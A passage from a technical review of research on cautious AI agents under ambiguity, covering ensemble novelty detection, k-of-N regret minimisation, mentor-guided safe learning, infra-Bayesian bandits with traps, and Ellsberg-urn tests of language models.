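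The test used yellow marbles, which neither the ensemble nor the top policy had seen. The agent chose between two urns of ten marbles. One held only white marbles, and the other held one of the 66 possible mixtures of red, green and yellow. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five agents from different random seeds and tested each on every mixture in 100 orderings, because the order in which the marbles were listed slightly affected the networks. This gave 33,000 choices for each reward they had assigned to blue.

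The ensemble disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles rose, but its mean value still followed the balance of green and red. Agents trained with blue marbles worth −1 chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles rose, while those trained with blue marbles worth +1 or +2 chose it less often. The same method therefore produces *ambiguity-seeking* agents if novelty was rewarded in training, so the designer has to choose examples of novelty that train the intended behavior.

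In another version, the agents could not see the contents of the urns and learned about them over 20 draws. They drew first from the urn whose marbles were all the same colour, which makes sense because one draw reveals everything in it. After that, agents with bad experience of blue marbles mostly stayed with the white urn, and those with good experience moved to the other. An agent that cautiously stays with the white urn gets no evidence about the other one, so it can't discover that yellow marbles are valuable.

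These results are weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense. The top policy maximises average reward over its training tasks, and it avoids novelty because it lost points for choosing unfamiliar things in training. A Bayesian agent that expected yellow marbles to be worth less than 0 would make the same choices. Ellsberg's subjects avoided the unknown urn whichever colour won, and no single prior can explain that. Researchers would need to add a second bet with the prizes reversed to look for the same pattern in trained agents.

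Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried the method in a gridworld, a simulated room of 64 tiles with 20 marbles. The agent could see two tiles in each direction and had 80 steps to collect green marbles and avoid red ones. The top policy again trained with blue marbles, worth either +1 or −1, and then met a new grey marble in 200 random layouts. Agents with good experience of blue picked up more grey marbles and still avoided red ones. Agents with bad experience picked up fewer grey marbles but also slightly fewer green ones, because green marbles were harder to reach while avoiding two other colours. In this test the top policy responded to the ensemble's mean as well as its disagreement, and treated an unusual mean as another sign of novelty.

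The method fails if the top policy can bypass the ensemble. If it could see the marbles directly, it could learn that blue marbles lose points and ignore the ensemble's disagreement, and then it would have no basis for deciding what to do with a yellow one. Information can also leak through the ensemble, because 20 separate values may reveal which colour an urn holds. The urn experiments therefore reduced them to a mean and a standard deviation, though the gridworld agents received all the values and still behaved as intended. Hiding the situation from the top policy also prevents it from learning to be curious in a kitchen but careful in a chemical plant, because it can't tell which one it is in. Grau-Moya and colleagues left this problem for later work.

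### Guarding against the worst reward functions

The top policy must be trained on unfamiliar situations before it can be cautious in them. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021; extended version 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need this training. The agent learns only from familiar situations and receives no rewards after training, so it has to be cautious the first time it meets an unfamiliar one.

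In the researchers' first task, the agent sees an image and picks one of eleven actions. The training images are 60,000 handwritten digits. Ten of the actions stand for the digits and earn 1 point if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers think of it as asking for help, but the agent is given only its number. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or handwritten letters. A person would probably choose the eleventh action, since it has always earned points. An agent that trains one network to predict each action's reward, and picks the action with the highest prediction, chooses the eleventh for less than 2% of the clothing images. The network has to predict rewards for the ten digit actions on an image unlike any it has seen, and the agent passes over the eleventh action if any of those predictions exceeds 0.25.

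Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward of each action, with different starting parameters and the training images in different orders. They treat the networks as samples from the agent's belief about the reward function. On new images, the networks' predictions often differ about which label will earn a reward. For the eleventh action, every network learned to predict 0.25 regardless of the image, because that action's reward never varied.

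The agent then computes a policy with *k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation*, a variant of an algorithm for games such as poker. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw N of the networks and calculate the current policy's expected reward under each.
2. Average the reward predictions of the k networks under which the policy does worst.
3. Calculate each action's *regret*, which here means how much more it would have earned than the policy did under this average, and add it to a running total.
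4. Update the policy so that it picks each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative amounts.

The researchers needed 2,000 networks because they ran 100 rounds with up to 20 new networks in each. Over the rounds, the policy approaches the one with the best average reward under the worst k of N sampled reward functions. If N is large, this objective is close to the conditional value-at-risk from the bridge problem, with k/N as the worst fraction. The designer chooses k and N to set how cautious the agent is. A setting of 1-of-20 is very cautious, while 10-of-10 averages over all the sampled networks.

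Suppose that for some new image 70% of the networks predict a reward of 1 for the label "8" and the rest predict 0. The value of choosing "8" then depends on the setting:

| Setting | Value of "8" | Value of help |
|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 5-of-10 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 1-of-10 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 1-of-20 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

The two cautious settings favour help over "8", and the other two favour "8".

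The agent can also randomise. If half the networks predict a reward of 1 for "3" and the other half predict it for "8", a coin toss between the two labels has an expected reward of 0.5 under every network, so even the 1-of-20 agent prefers the toss to asking for help. This is the same hedge as with Ellsberg's urn. When the networks are evenly split over more labels, the hedge has a lower expected reward, and with five or more labels it earns less than asking for help.

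Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested the policies in two ways, running the algorithm separately for each image or once for a whole set of images. The table shows how often the 1-of-20 agent asked for help.

| Images | Run for each image | Run for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |
| Familiar digits | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The gap between the columns is large because separate runs let the algorithm find a different worst network for each image, much as a rectangular adversary weakens each bridge in turn. A single run for the whole set must use the same k networks as the worst case for all the images together. A network may make a pessimistic prediction for one shoe and an optimistic one for the next, so the networks' averages over thousands of images differ much less.

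The letters that the 1-of-20 agent did not ask about usually looked like digits. For example, it labelled O as 0 and Z as 2. The networks agree on such images, so the agent has no sign that they are new. The method therefore gives little protection against mistaking a letter for a digit in the cases where that mistake is most likely.

Caution slightly lowered the score on familiar digits. With separate runs, the 1-of-20 agent was correct on 96.9% of them, against 99.4% for the 10-of-10 agent. Counting the 0.25 points for each request for help, the 1-of-20 agent scored about 0.018 points less per digit than the 10-of-10 agent. The researchers set no rewards for clothing, but if every label were wrong, asking for help 89% of the time would earn about 0.22 points per image, and an agent that never asked would earn nothing. On those figures, the 1-of-20 agent does better overall once more than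 about one image in 13 shows clothing.

The amount of training data also affected caution, but less data did not always make agents more cautious. To test this, Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards, so that one example was no longer enough to learn the reward for asking for help, the eleventh action. With 1% of the digits, agents with more cautious settings did not ask for help more often on new images, because the ensemble had not learned that asking gives a small, steady reward. With 10%, they did, and the effect was stronger than with the full set. However, they also asked more often on familiar digits, where they did not need help. The 1-of-20 agent asked on 9.1% of these, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set.

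An agent that always asks for help when it detects something new would do well in the first task, but the next task has no help action. Choosing label a earns a + 1 points if it is correct and loses (a + 2)/9 points if it is wrong. If all digits are equally common, always choosing any one label earns −0.1 points on average, but higher labels carry higher stakes. A guess of 0 gains 1 point or loses 0.22, while a guess of 9 gains 10 or loses 1.22. When shown clothing instead of digits, the more cautious agents chose lower labels on average, although nothing in their training indicated that low labels were safer.

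Another version adds a help action that earns 0.05 when a signal shows that help is available and −11/9 when it is not. With new images, the cautious agents often asked for help when it was available. They never asked when it was unavailable, and chose low labels instead. Caution reduced accuracy on familiar digits more in this version. With help available and separate runs, the 1-of-20 agent labelled only 84% of them correctly, compared with 99% for the 10-of-10 agent.

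### From single choices to driving

The last task is a simple driving simulation that never ends. The agent earns 1 point for each space it moves forward and loses 2 for each space it drives off the road. If it hits an obstacle, it loses twice the car's speed, which can reach 3. Obstacles appear only beside the road in training but can also appear on it in the test, where the car can go faster than is safe for the distance the agent can see.

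The 20-of-20 agent, which averages over the reward functions, drove at full speed almost all the time. Agents with lower values of k drove more slowly, hit obstacles less often and were going more slowly when they did. The agents had never seen an obstacle on the road, but some of the networks predicted that hitting one there would reduce the reward as much as hitting one beside it. A cautious agent gives those networks more weight. If no network had learned from the training data that obstacles were bad anywhere, the agent would have had no reason to slow down.

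For this task, Mohammedalamen and colleagues had to extend k-of-N training, because earlier guarantees covered only tasks with a fixed number of steps. In those tasks, the algorithm keeps a separate rule for every combination of state and time step, which is impossible if the task never ends. They proved that one rule per state is enough when later rewards are discounted and the agent is unsure only of the rewards. After T rounds, with probability 1 − p, the best policy found so far is within

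ε = 2U √(|A| / T) / (1 − λ) + 4U √( 2 ln(1/p) / T )

of the best possible k-of-N value. Here U is the size of the largest reward, |A| is the number of actions and λ is the discount factor. The formula measures returns on the same scale as single rewards, so no policy can be worth more than U or less than −U.

The bound shrinks to zero as T grows, but slowly. The driving task has five actions, and λ is 0.99. With U at 6, the penalty for a collision at top speed, the first term is about 268 after 100 rounds, which is too large for the bound to be useful when the return lies between −6 and 6. Reducing that term to 1 would take about 7 million rounds. The policies' values levelled off quickly in the experiments, which is better evidence that 100 rounds were enough.

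A more serious limit is that the agent must know how the new world works. It plans with the true probabilities of where obstacles will appear and how the car will move, and is unsure only of the rewards. Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduce their paper with a self-driving car that drives in snow for the first time. But snow makes tyres slip, which changes the transition probabilities, and their method does not cover such changes. They note that uncertain transitions make the problem much harder, because the agent may then need a policy that depends on its whole history.

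The method also needs a lot of computation for such small tasks. The driving ensemble took about 833 hours of processor time to train, and the algorithm has to evaluate the policy exactly under N reward functions in every round. The current version stores a separate rule for each state, so it can't handle large problems without approximations.

### Which action is safe?

Neither method needs a designer to say which action is safe. Both treat an action as safe if the ensemble agrees that its reward will be high enough, so the agent must have learned about that action's rewards in familiar situations. An emergency brake that the agent never used in training would look as uncertain as any other untried action.

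Grau-Moya and colleagues' agent needs examples of novelty, with rewards, to learn whether novelty is dangerous. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent can do without them, but the designer has to set how cautious it is by choosing k and N.

The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. All 2,000 networks predict that asking for help with a picture of a shoe will give a reward of 0.25, because asking for help with a digit always did. If the helper could help only with digits, the reward for shoes might be much lower, but the agent would still ask with full confidence. The version with an availability signal avoids this problem only because its training data included examples of what happens when help is unavailable.

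### Asking a mentor

In these experiments, asking for help earns points, but the agent does not learn from the help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead studies an agent that can ask a mentor and learn from the answer. The paper begins with a problem that no agent can reliably solve alone. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. An agent that has to try the actions to find out may never recover. If the agent can ask, the mentor shows it the action the mentor would take in the current state.

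The agent starts with no knowledge of which actions are safe. Whenever it asks a mentor for help because a state is unfamiliar, it records the state and the mentor's action. At every step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took that action. If that state is more than a threshold distance ε from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then to improve the learning algorithm's predictions of the mentor.

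This is safe only if advice carries over between similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from state s′ in state s changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states, where L is a constant that the agent does not need to know. They also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. With T steps and a state described by n numbers, they set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and prove two bounds:

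- The added chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor, summed over all T steps, shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor.
- The share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)).

Over a long enough run, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor and rarely has to ask. Its average reward also provably approaches the mentor's, even in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

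How long is long enough depends heavily on n. The next table applies the second bound, leaving out its constants.

| Numbers describing the state | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | T needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are worst-case limits, and an agent whose states fall into a few tight clusters could ask much less often. But if an agent's states vary widely in ten or more ways, the theorem alone gives little reason to expect it to become independent in any realistic time.

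The agent also inherits the mentor's faults, because the guarantee compares it only with the mentor. It doesn't need a list of safe actions, but it does need a good measure of distance. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk rose sharply at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as similar. Disagreement within an ensemble might be a practical substitute for distance, but it would treat a handwritten O as a familiar zero.

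## A bandit with a possible trap: worst-case choice against Bayesian choice

An agent with no mentor has to decide for itself whether an attractive option hides a danger. The simplest setting is the *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and learns about an arm only by pulling it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) adds a trap to this problem. One of its two arms gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other gives 1 point with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, nothing else can happen. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The reported losses imply that this happens on 1% of pulls, so the 0.7 arm averages 0.7 points per pull in a safe world and −9.3 in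 a risky one. The 0.3 arm averages 0.3 in both.

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to the risky world and maximises its average reward. Aryal and colleagues compared such agents with one that does not assign a probability to the risky world and instead plans for the worse of the two possible worlds. They built the second agent on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and choice that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop.

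### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Bayesian learning works well when the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, an assumption known as *realizability*. Without it, evidence can make an agent more confident in something false. Suppose a bet on a coin wins 1 point for heads and loses 4 for tails, so an agent should bet only if the probability of heads is above 0.8. The true probability is 0.7, but the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.9, which it initially treats as equally likely. After 200 tosses with 140 heads, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of 0.9. The agent therefore bets, expecting to gain 0.5 points each time, but it loses 0.5 on average, and further tosses tend to make it more confident in 0.9.

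In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as an attempt to analyse learning agents when the true environment may not be among their hypotheses. Adding hypotheses would solve the problem for a coin, but not in general. An agent's environment contains the agent itself and often other agents that are at least as complex, so the agent can't run an exact model of all of it. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Kosoy and Pathak give an example with two players who each try to learn the other's strategy and assume that it belongs to a certain class. But a strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and then at least one player's hypotheses don't include the opponent's actual strategy.

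The proposed solution comes from imprecise probability, where a hypothesis can be a set of distributions. Kosoy and a co-author with the pen name Diffractor set it out in a 2020 series of posts that starts with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. For the coin, one hypothesis is that heads has a probability between 0.6 and 0.95. An agent that plans for the worst value in this range expects to lose 1 point per bet, so it declines. The agent still needs a true hypothesis, but one is easier to supply because it can leave open whatever the agent cannot model.

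### Averages and worst cases

An agent that follows the maximin rule holds a set of probability distributions. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of *affine measures*. Each consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a reward function f the value

a(f) = λ · E_μ[f] + b.

When λ = 1 and b = 0, this is the ordinary expected reward. The scale λ and the offset b matter only after the agent has observed something. A policy's *lower expectation* is its lowest value under any affine measure in the set, and the agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation.

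An agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. A *classical mixture* takes a weighted average, as a Bayesian prior does. If Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ are sets of affine measures and Ψ₁ has weight w, the mixture contains every combination w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₂ with a₁ in Ψ₁ and a₂ in Ψ₂. A *Knightian mixture* pools the two sets without weights, so the agent plans for whichever is worse. The table shows what each mixture does in the trap bandit once the agent knows which arm is which.

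| Value per pull | Safe world | Risky world | Classical mixture, 1% risky | Knightian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 arm | 0.7 | −9.3 | 0.6 | −9.3 |
| 0.3 arm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An agent can combine classical and Knightian mixtures by nesting one inside the other. In the trap bandit, each arm is equally likely to be the 0.7 arm, so Aryal and colleagues use a classical mixture over which arm it is, and a Knightian mixture over whether the world is safe or risky. If every hypothesis is a single affine measure and all the mixtures are classical, an infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian one. They checked this on four bandits without traps, and the two agents made exactly the same choices.

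### An update that keeps to the plan

The offset solves a problem that arises when an agent facing ambiguity receives new evidence. Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, can illustrate it. Suppose someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $100. If not, the agent bets on red or black and wins $100 if the bet is right. Before the draw, a plan to bet on red is equivalent to Ellsberg's bet on red or yellow, and a plan to bet on black is equivalent to his bet on black or yellow. A maximin agent therefore plans to bet on black, because that plan is worth $67 in the worst case and the plan to bet on red is worth only $33.

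Now suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. One way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each possible mix and then take the worst case. If the urn contains no black balls, the ball must be red, so a bet on black is worth $0 in the worst case. A bet on red is worth at least $33 with any mix. The agent would therefore bet on red, against its plan, even though the plan already allowed for what it has learned.

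The infra-Bayesian update changes each affine measure in two ways. It removes the probability of the histories that the observation has ruled out, without scaling the rest back up to 1. It then adds the expected reward from those histories to the offset:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and g is the reward. The observation rules out the branch with a yellow ball, so the offset becomes $100 times the probability of yellow.

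| Black balls in the urn | Offset from yellow | Value of a bet on red | Value of a bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $67 | $100 | $67 |
| 60 | $0 | $33 | $67 |

The lowest value is $33 for red and $67 for black, the same as before the draw, so the agent bets on black. A last step rescales the set so that a sure reward of 0 is worth 0 and a sure reward of 1 is worth 1, which does not affect the ranking. Because the update is linear, it creates no new corners in the set of affine measures. Aryal and colleagues' program can therefore store only the corners, which here are the urns with 0 and 60 black balls.

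The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice depends on a reward it can no longer receive. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, the offset would be zero and the agent would bet on red, even though its evidence about the ball would be the same.

### How the agents did

Aryal and colleagues ran the trap bandit with 99% of worlds risky and again with 1% risky. Judging from the regrets, each run lasted 100 pulls. *Greedy* agents always pull the arm with the higher value. Agents that use *Thompson sampling* draw one hypothesis at random, with probabilities set by their beliefs, and pull the arm that would be best if it were true. In the table, the prior is the agent's initial probability that the world is risky, and the catastrophe rate is the share of runs in which the agent lost 1,000 points.

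| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
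| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent and the greedy Bayesian with a 99% prior got the same results in mostly risky worlds. Their median regret of 9.6 is the expected loss from a single pull of the trapped arm. They couldn't avoid that arm because they first had to find out which of the two it was. By a rough calculation, finding out took about three pulls of the trapped arm on average, which would cause a catastrophe in about 3% of runs.

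The Bayesian agent with a 1% prior looked for the 0.7 arm and stayed with it. Only a catastrophe reveals the trap, and even in a risky world, 99% of pulls on that arm don't cause one. In the median run, the agent had pulled the trapped arm about 64 times by the end. In over a third of runs, no catastrophe occurred, and the agent could stay with that arm through the last pull.

When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lost it 0.4 points on almost every pull. Its median total regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian agent. Medians leave out rare disasters, which makes the Bayesian agent look better. But even with the 1% of risky worlds included, its average regret would be roughly 7 points, against 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

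The same losses show how pessimistic a Bayesian has to be to avoid the trap. Let π be its probability that the world is risky. A pull of the 0.7 arm instead of the 0.3 arm gains 0.4 points in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a greedy Bayesian avoids it if

9.6π > 0.4(1 − π),

which means that π is above about 4%. This is approximate arithmetic from the reported regrets, and it applies to an agent that considers one pull at a time. An agent that planned all 100 pulls could count on stopping after the first catastrophe, and its threshold would be nearer 6%.

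This weakens the claim in the paper's title. In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms Bayesian agents whose prior probability of a risky world is below about 4%. A greedy Bayesian with a prior of 10% or 50% would also avoid the trap and should do about as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the worst case. The experiment shows that a prior of 1% is disastrous when 99% of worlds are risky, and that an agent can avoid the disaster without choosing a prior.

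Another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments has the same limitation. One arm pays 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process chooses new values before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it at least 0.4 points per pull on average. It does so even if the first arm keeps paying more, since an adversary could be keeping that arm's probability high only until the agent switches. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of one particular pair of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the second.

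They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the hidden state depends on a prediction of the agent's own policy. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so nothing was ambiguous. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and accounted for their effect on the prediction, which an agent with a single probability distribution could also do.

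### What a learner can guarantee

In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret grows by about 0.4 points per pull throughout the run. The agent never learns that the world is safe, because the 0.3 arm it keeps pulling behaves the same way in both worlds. Learning theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

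Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove that this is possible for many problems with Knightian uncertainty. In their framework, a model M assigns each action a a set M(a) of outcome distributions. In every round an adversary picks a distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The regret over T rounds is

T · (max over a of min over P in M(a) of E_P[r]) − (expected total reward),

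where r is the reward and M is a model that the environment obeys. The agent is thus competing with the reward that the best action *guarantees* under a true model. This is an easier target than the reward of the best action in hindsight, which earlier research had shown to be out of reach in some problems of this kind.

Appel and Kosoy show that for tasks that restart every H steps, with S states and A actions, regret over T repetitions can be kept to about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With the new bound, the average regret per repetition falls like 1/√T.

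Their algorithm estimates the outcome probabilities for every action, then picks an action, partly at random, that should either earn a good reward or help to tell the remaining models apart. The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor who reliably makes money if the model is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor, the pessimist, makes money if the odds imply more reward than the agent receives. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore keep winning, so the odds can't conflict with the true model or overstate the reward for long.

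The guarantee assumes that at least one model in the agent's class is true, although that model may be very vague, and that the agent knows how outcomes translate into rewards. It also assumes that each round starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, but together they largely settle which problems allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1.

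In the trap bandit, the guarantee depends on how the designer divides the hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues' agent treats "safe or risky" as one vague hypothesis, under which the best guaranteed reward is 0.3 per pull, and it soon earns that much. If the designer enters "safe" and "risky" as two separate models, the guaranteed reward under the safe model is 0.7. An agent with low regret on both models must earn nearly 0.7 per pull over a long run in a safe world, so it has to try the 0.7 arm for long enough to find out whether that arm is trapped. In a risky world, it will probably suffer a catastrophe while doing so. According to the theory, the average loss from such catastrophes becomes negligible in a long enough run.

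The run may have to be very long before the bound is useful. The theory scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so one unit equals 1,001 points in the trap bandit. Leaving out constants, a regret of √T units over T pulls falls below 0.4 points per pull only after about 6 million pulls. For a run of 100 pulls, the bound is too loose to give useful protection.

Kosoy and Pathak studied how much computation such learning needs. With only a few arms, as in the trap bandit, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits achieves √T regret efficiently. The problem is harder with infinitely many arms, but Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for one version. In that version, the arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome.

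The algorithm plays one arm at a time, in blocks. During a block it tracks how far the average outcome lies from anything its earlier evidence supports, and it ends the block when the discrepancy is large enough to be informative. An arm that behaves as expected can therefore get many more pulls than a surprising one. The number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of T. Regret is at most about λ log T + T/λ for a parameter λ. Setting λ near √T makes both terms grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is almost the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak first obtained a T^(2/3) bound with fixed-length blocks, and they credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

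Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle generalized to any number of dimensions) or the ball of arms with a polytope that has many faces. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner is not enough to make an infra-Bayesian learner practical.

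### Is it irrational to avoid ambiguity?

Many Bayesians regard ambiguity aversion as a bias that an ideal agent would not have. They can cite a result in statistics that, under broad conditions, for every decision rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every possible world. In the trap bandit, for example, a greedy Bayesian with a 99% prior got the same results as the infra-Bayesian agent.

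But the result shows only that some prior would have led to equally good choices, not that the infra-Bayesian agent chose badly. It doesn't identify that prior, and following Bayes' rule with a different one can lead to bad choices, as it did for the Bayesian agent with a 1% prior, which had a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The prior that matches a maximin agent may also change from one choice to the next, as it does with Ellsberg's bets on the three-colour urn. A critic can call this incoherent, but a defender can reply that the agent was never meant to have a single prior.

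The charge of inconsistency over time is more serious for a simple maximin agent. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 for heads, and another costs the same and pays $1.10 for tails. Each has a worst-case expected value of −6 cents, so the agent refuses either one on its own. Now suppose a second, fair coin decides which bet is on offer. If the agent has to answer before the fair coin lands, accepting has an expected value of +5 cents whatever the first coin's odds, so it accepts. If it sees the fair coin's result first and updates in the ordinary way, it refuses. It would therefore pay up to 5 cents not to see the result.

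The infra-Bayesian update removes this conflict. The offset carries the value of the bet that the fair coin ruled out, so accepting is still worth 5 cents after the coin lands, and the agent keeps to its plan. Whether this is rational depends on whether a reward from a branch that did not happen should affect a choice. In the trap bandit, the plan to find the 0.3 arm and stay with it has the best worst case both at the start and after every pull. An agent that updated each world separately by Bayes' rule would therefore be just as cautious, so the trap bandit can't answer this question.

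Another Bayesian explanation of ambiguity aversion is suspicion. People who offer bets often know something that the other side doesn't, so a Bayesian has good reason to refuse a bet at unknown odds. The trap bandit fits this explanation because the trap is always on the arm that seems to give more reward. A Bayesian who thought there was even a 1 in 20 chance of such a trick would avoid the 0.7 arm.

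Defenders of infra-Bayesianism usually answer that a wrong prior is dangerous. The 1% prior shows how large that danger can be, but Aryal and colleagues tested only overconfidence in safety. A Bayesian with a 99% prior in mostly safe worlds would also have been wrong, and would have lost about as much as the infra-Bayesian agent did there. Both the safe and the risky world were among every agent's hypotheses, so the experiment tests priors that favor the wrong hypothesis. It doesn't test cases where the true hypothesis is missing, which is the problem that led to the theory.

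The worst-case guarantee also covers only the worlds in the set, and adding a world can change the agent's choice in strange ways. Suppose the designer adds a third world, in which both arms have the trap. There the 0.7 arm is worth −9.3 and the 0.3 arm −9.7. These are also the two arms' lowest values over all three worlds, so the agent now prefers the 0.7 arm. It risks the trap in a world where the 0.3 arm is safe, to do 0.4 points better in a world where neither arm is. A defender of the worst-case rule can fix this by putting the third world in a classical mixture with the other two. The agent then stays with the 0.3 arm unless the third world has a weight above 96%. But this requires a probability for the third world, and Knightian uncertainty was supposed to make such probabilities unnecessary.

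A worst-case rule also ignores how much reward the agent gives up. If catastrophes were so rare that the 0.7 arm averaged 0.29 points per pull in a risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent would still pull the 0.3 arm. It would give up 0.4 points per pull in safe worlds to gain 0.01 in risky ones. A Bayesian agent would pull the 0.3 arm only if it was about 98% sure that the world was risky.

As with a robust planner, the agent's choice depends heavily on what the designer puts in the set. Suppose the designer can say only that the probability of a risky world is at most r. The 0.7 arm is then worth 0.7 − 10r in the worst case, and the agent avoids it if r is above 4%. The greedy Bayesian has the same threshold, so the designers of both agents have to form a view about the probability of a risky world. The infra-Bayesian designer's task is easier, because people can often say that a risk might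 exceed 4% without being able to say what it is. The designer loses that advantage by setting r to 1 just because nothing rules out a risky world. The agent then gives up 0.4 points per pull in every safe world, even if only one world in a million is risky.

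## What language models choose, and whether it fits what they say

The designers of the agents described so far decided how cautious those agents should be by choosing a prior, an ambiguity set or a training environment. Nobody explicitly decides this for a language model that answers questions about bets or patients, so researchers ask models such questions and record their choices. They sometimes also ask the models to estimate the probability of each outcome.

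### Ellsberg's urns for language models

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several models a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem. One urn contains 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other contains 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The model picks an urn and wins an imaginary cash prize if the ball drawn from it is red. The prize was $30 in the printed example, but the researchers varied the amount, the wording and the order of the options between trials. They do not report the number of trials or the full range of prizes.

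The models were Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, and two versions of Olmo3 with 7 billion parameters. Some of these "think", or write out their reasoning before they answer. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a preference that Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger than typical human ambiguity aversion. The instruct version of Olmo3, which doesn't think, looked neutral between the urns only because it mostly followed the order in which the options appeared.

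When the odds were known, Qwen3-4B with thinking switched from a sure sum to a gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum, so a general dislike of risk does not explain the result.

Still, a rate near 100% can come from a weak preference. If a model treats red and black as equally likely in the unknown urn, the two bets have the same expected value, and the prompt forces it to pick one. Tak and colleagues also had the models always give their most probable answer, so even a very slight lean towards the known urn would make them choose it every time. Ellsberg's variation, in which the known urn is slightly worse, would distinguish a weak preference from a strong one. A model that only breaks ties in favour of known odds would switch once the known urn held 24 red balls out of 50. A maximin agent that considers every mix of balls in the unknown urn possible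 would stay with the known urn until it held no red balls.

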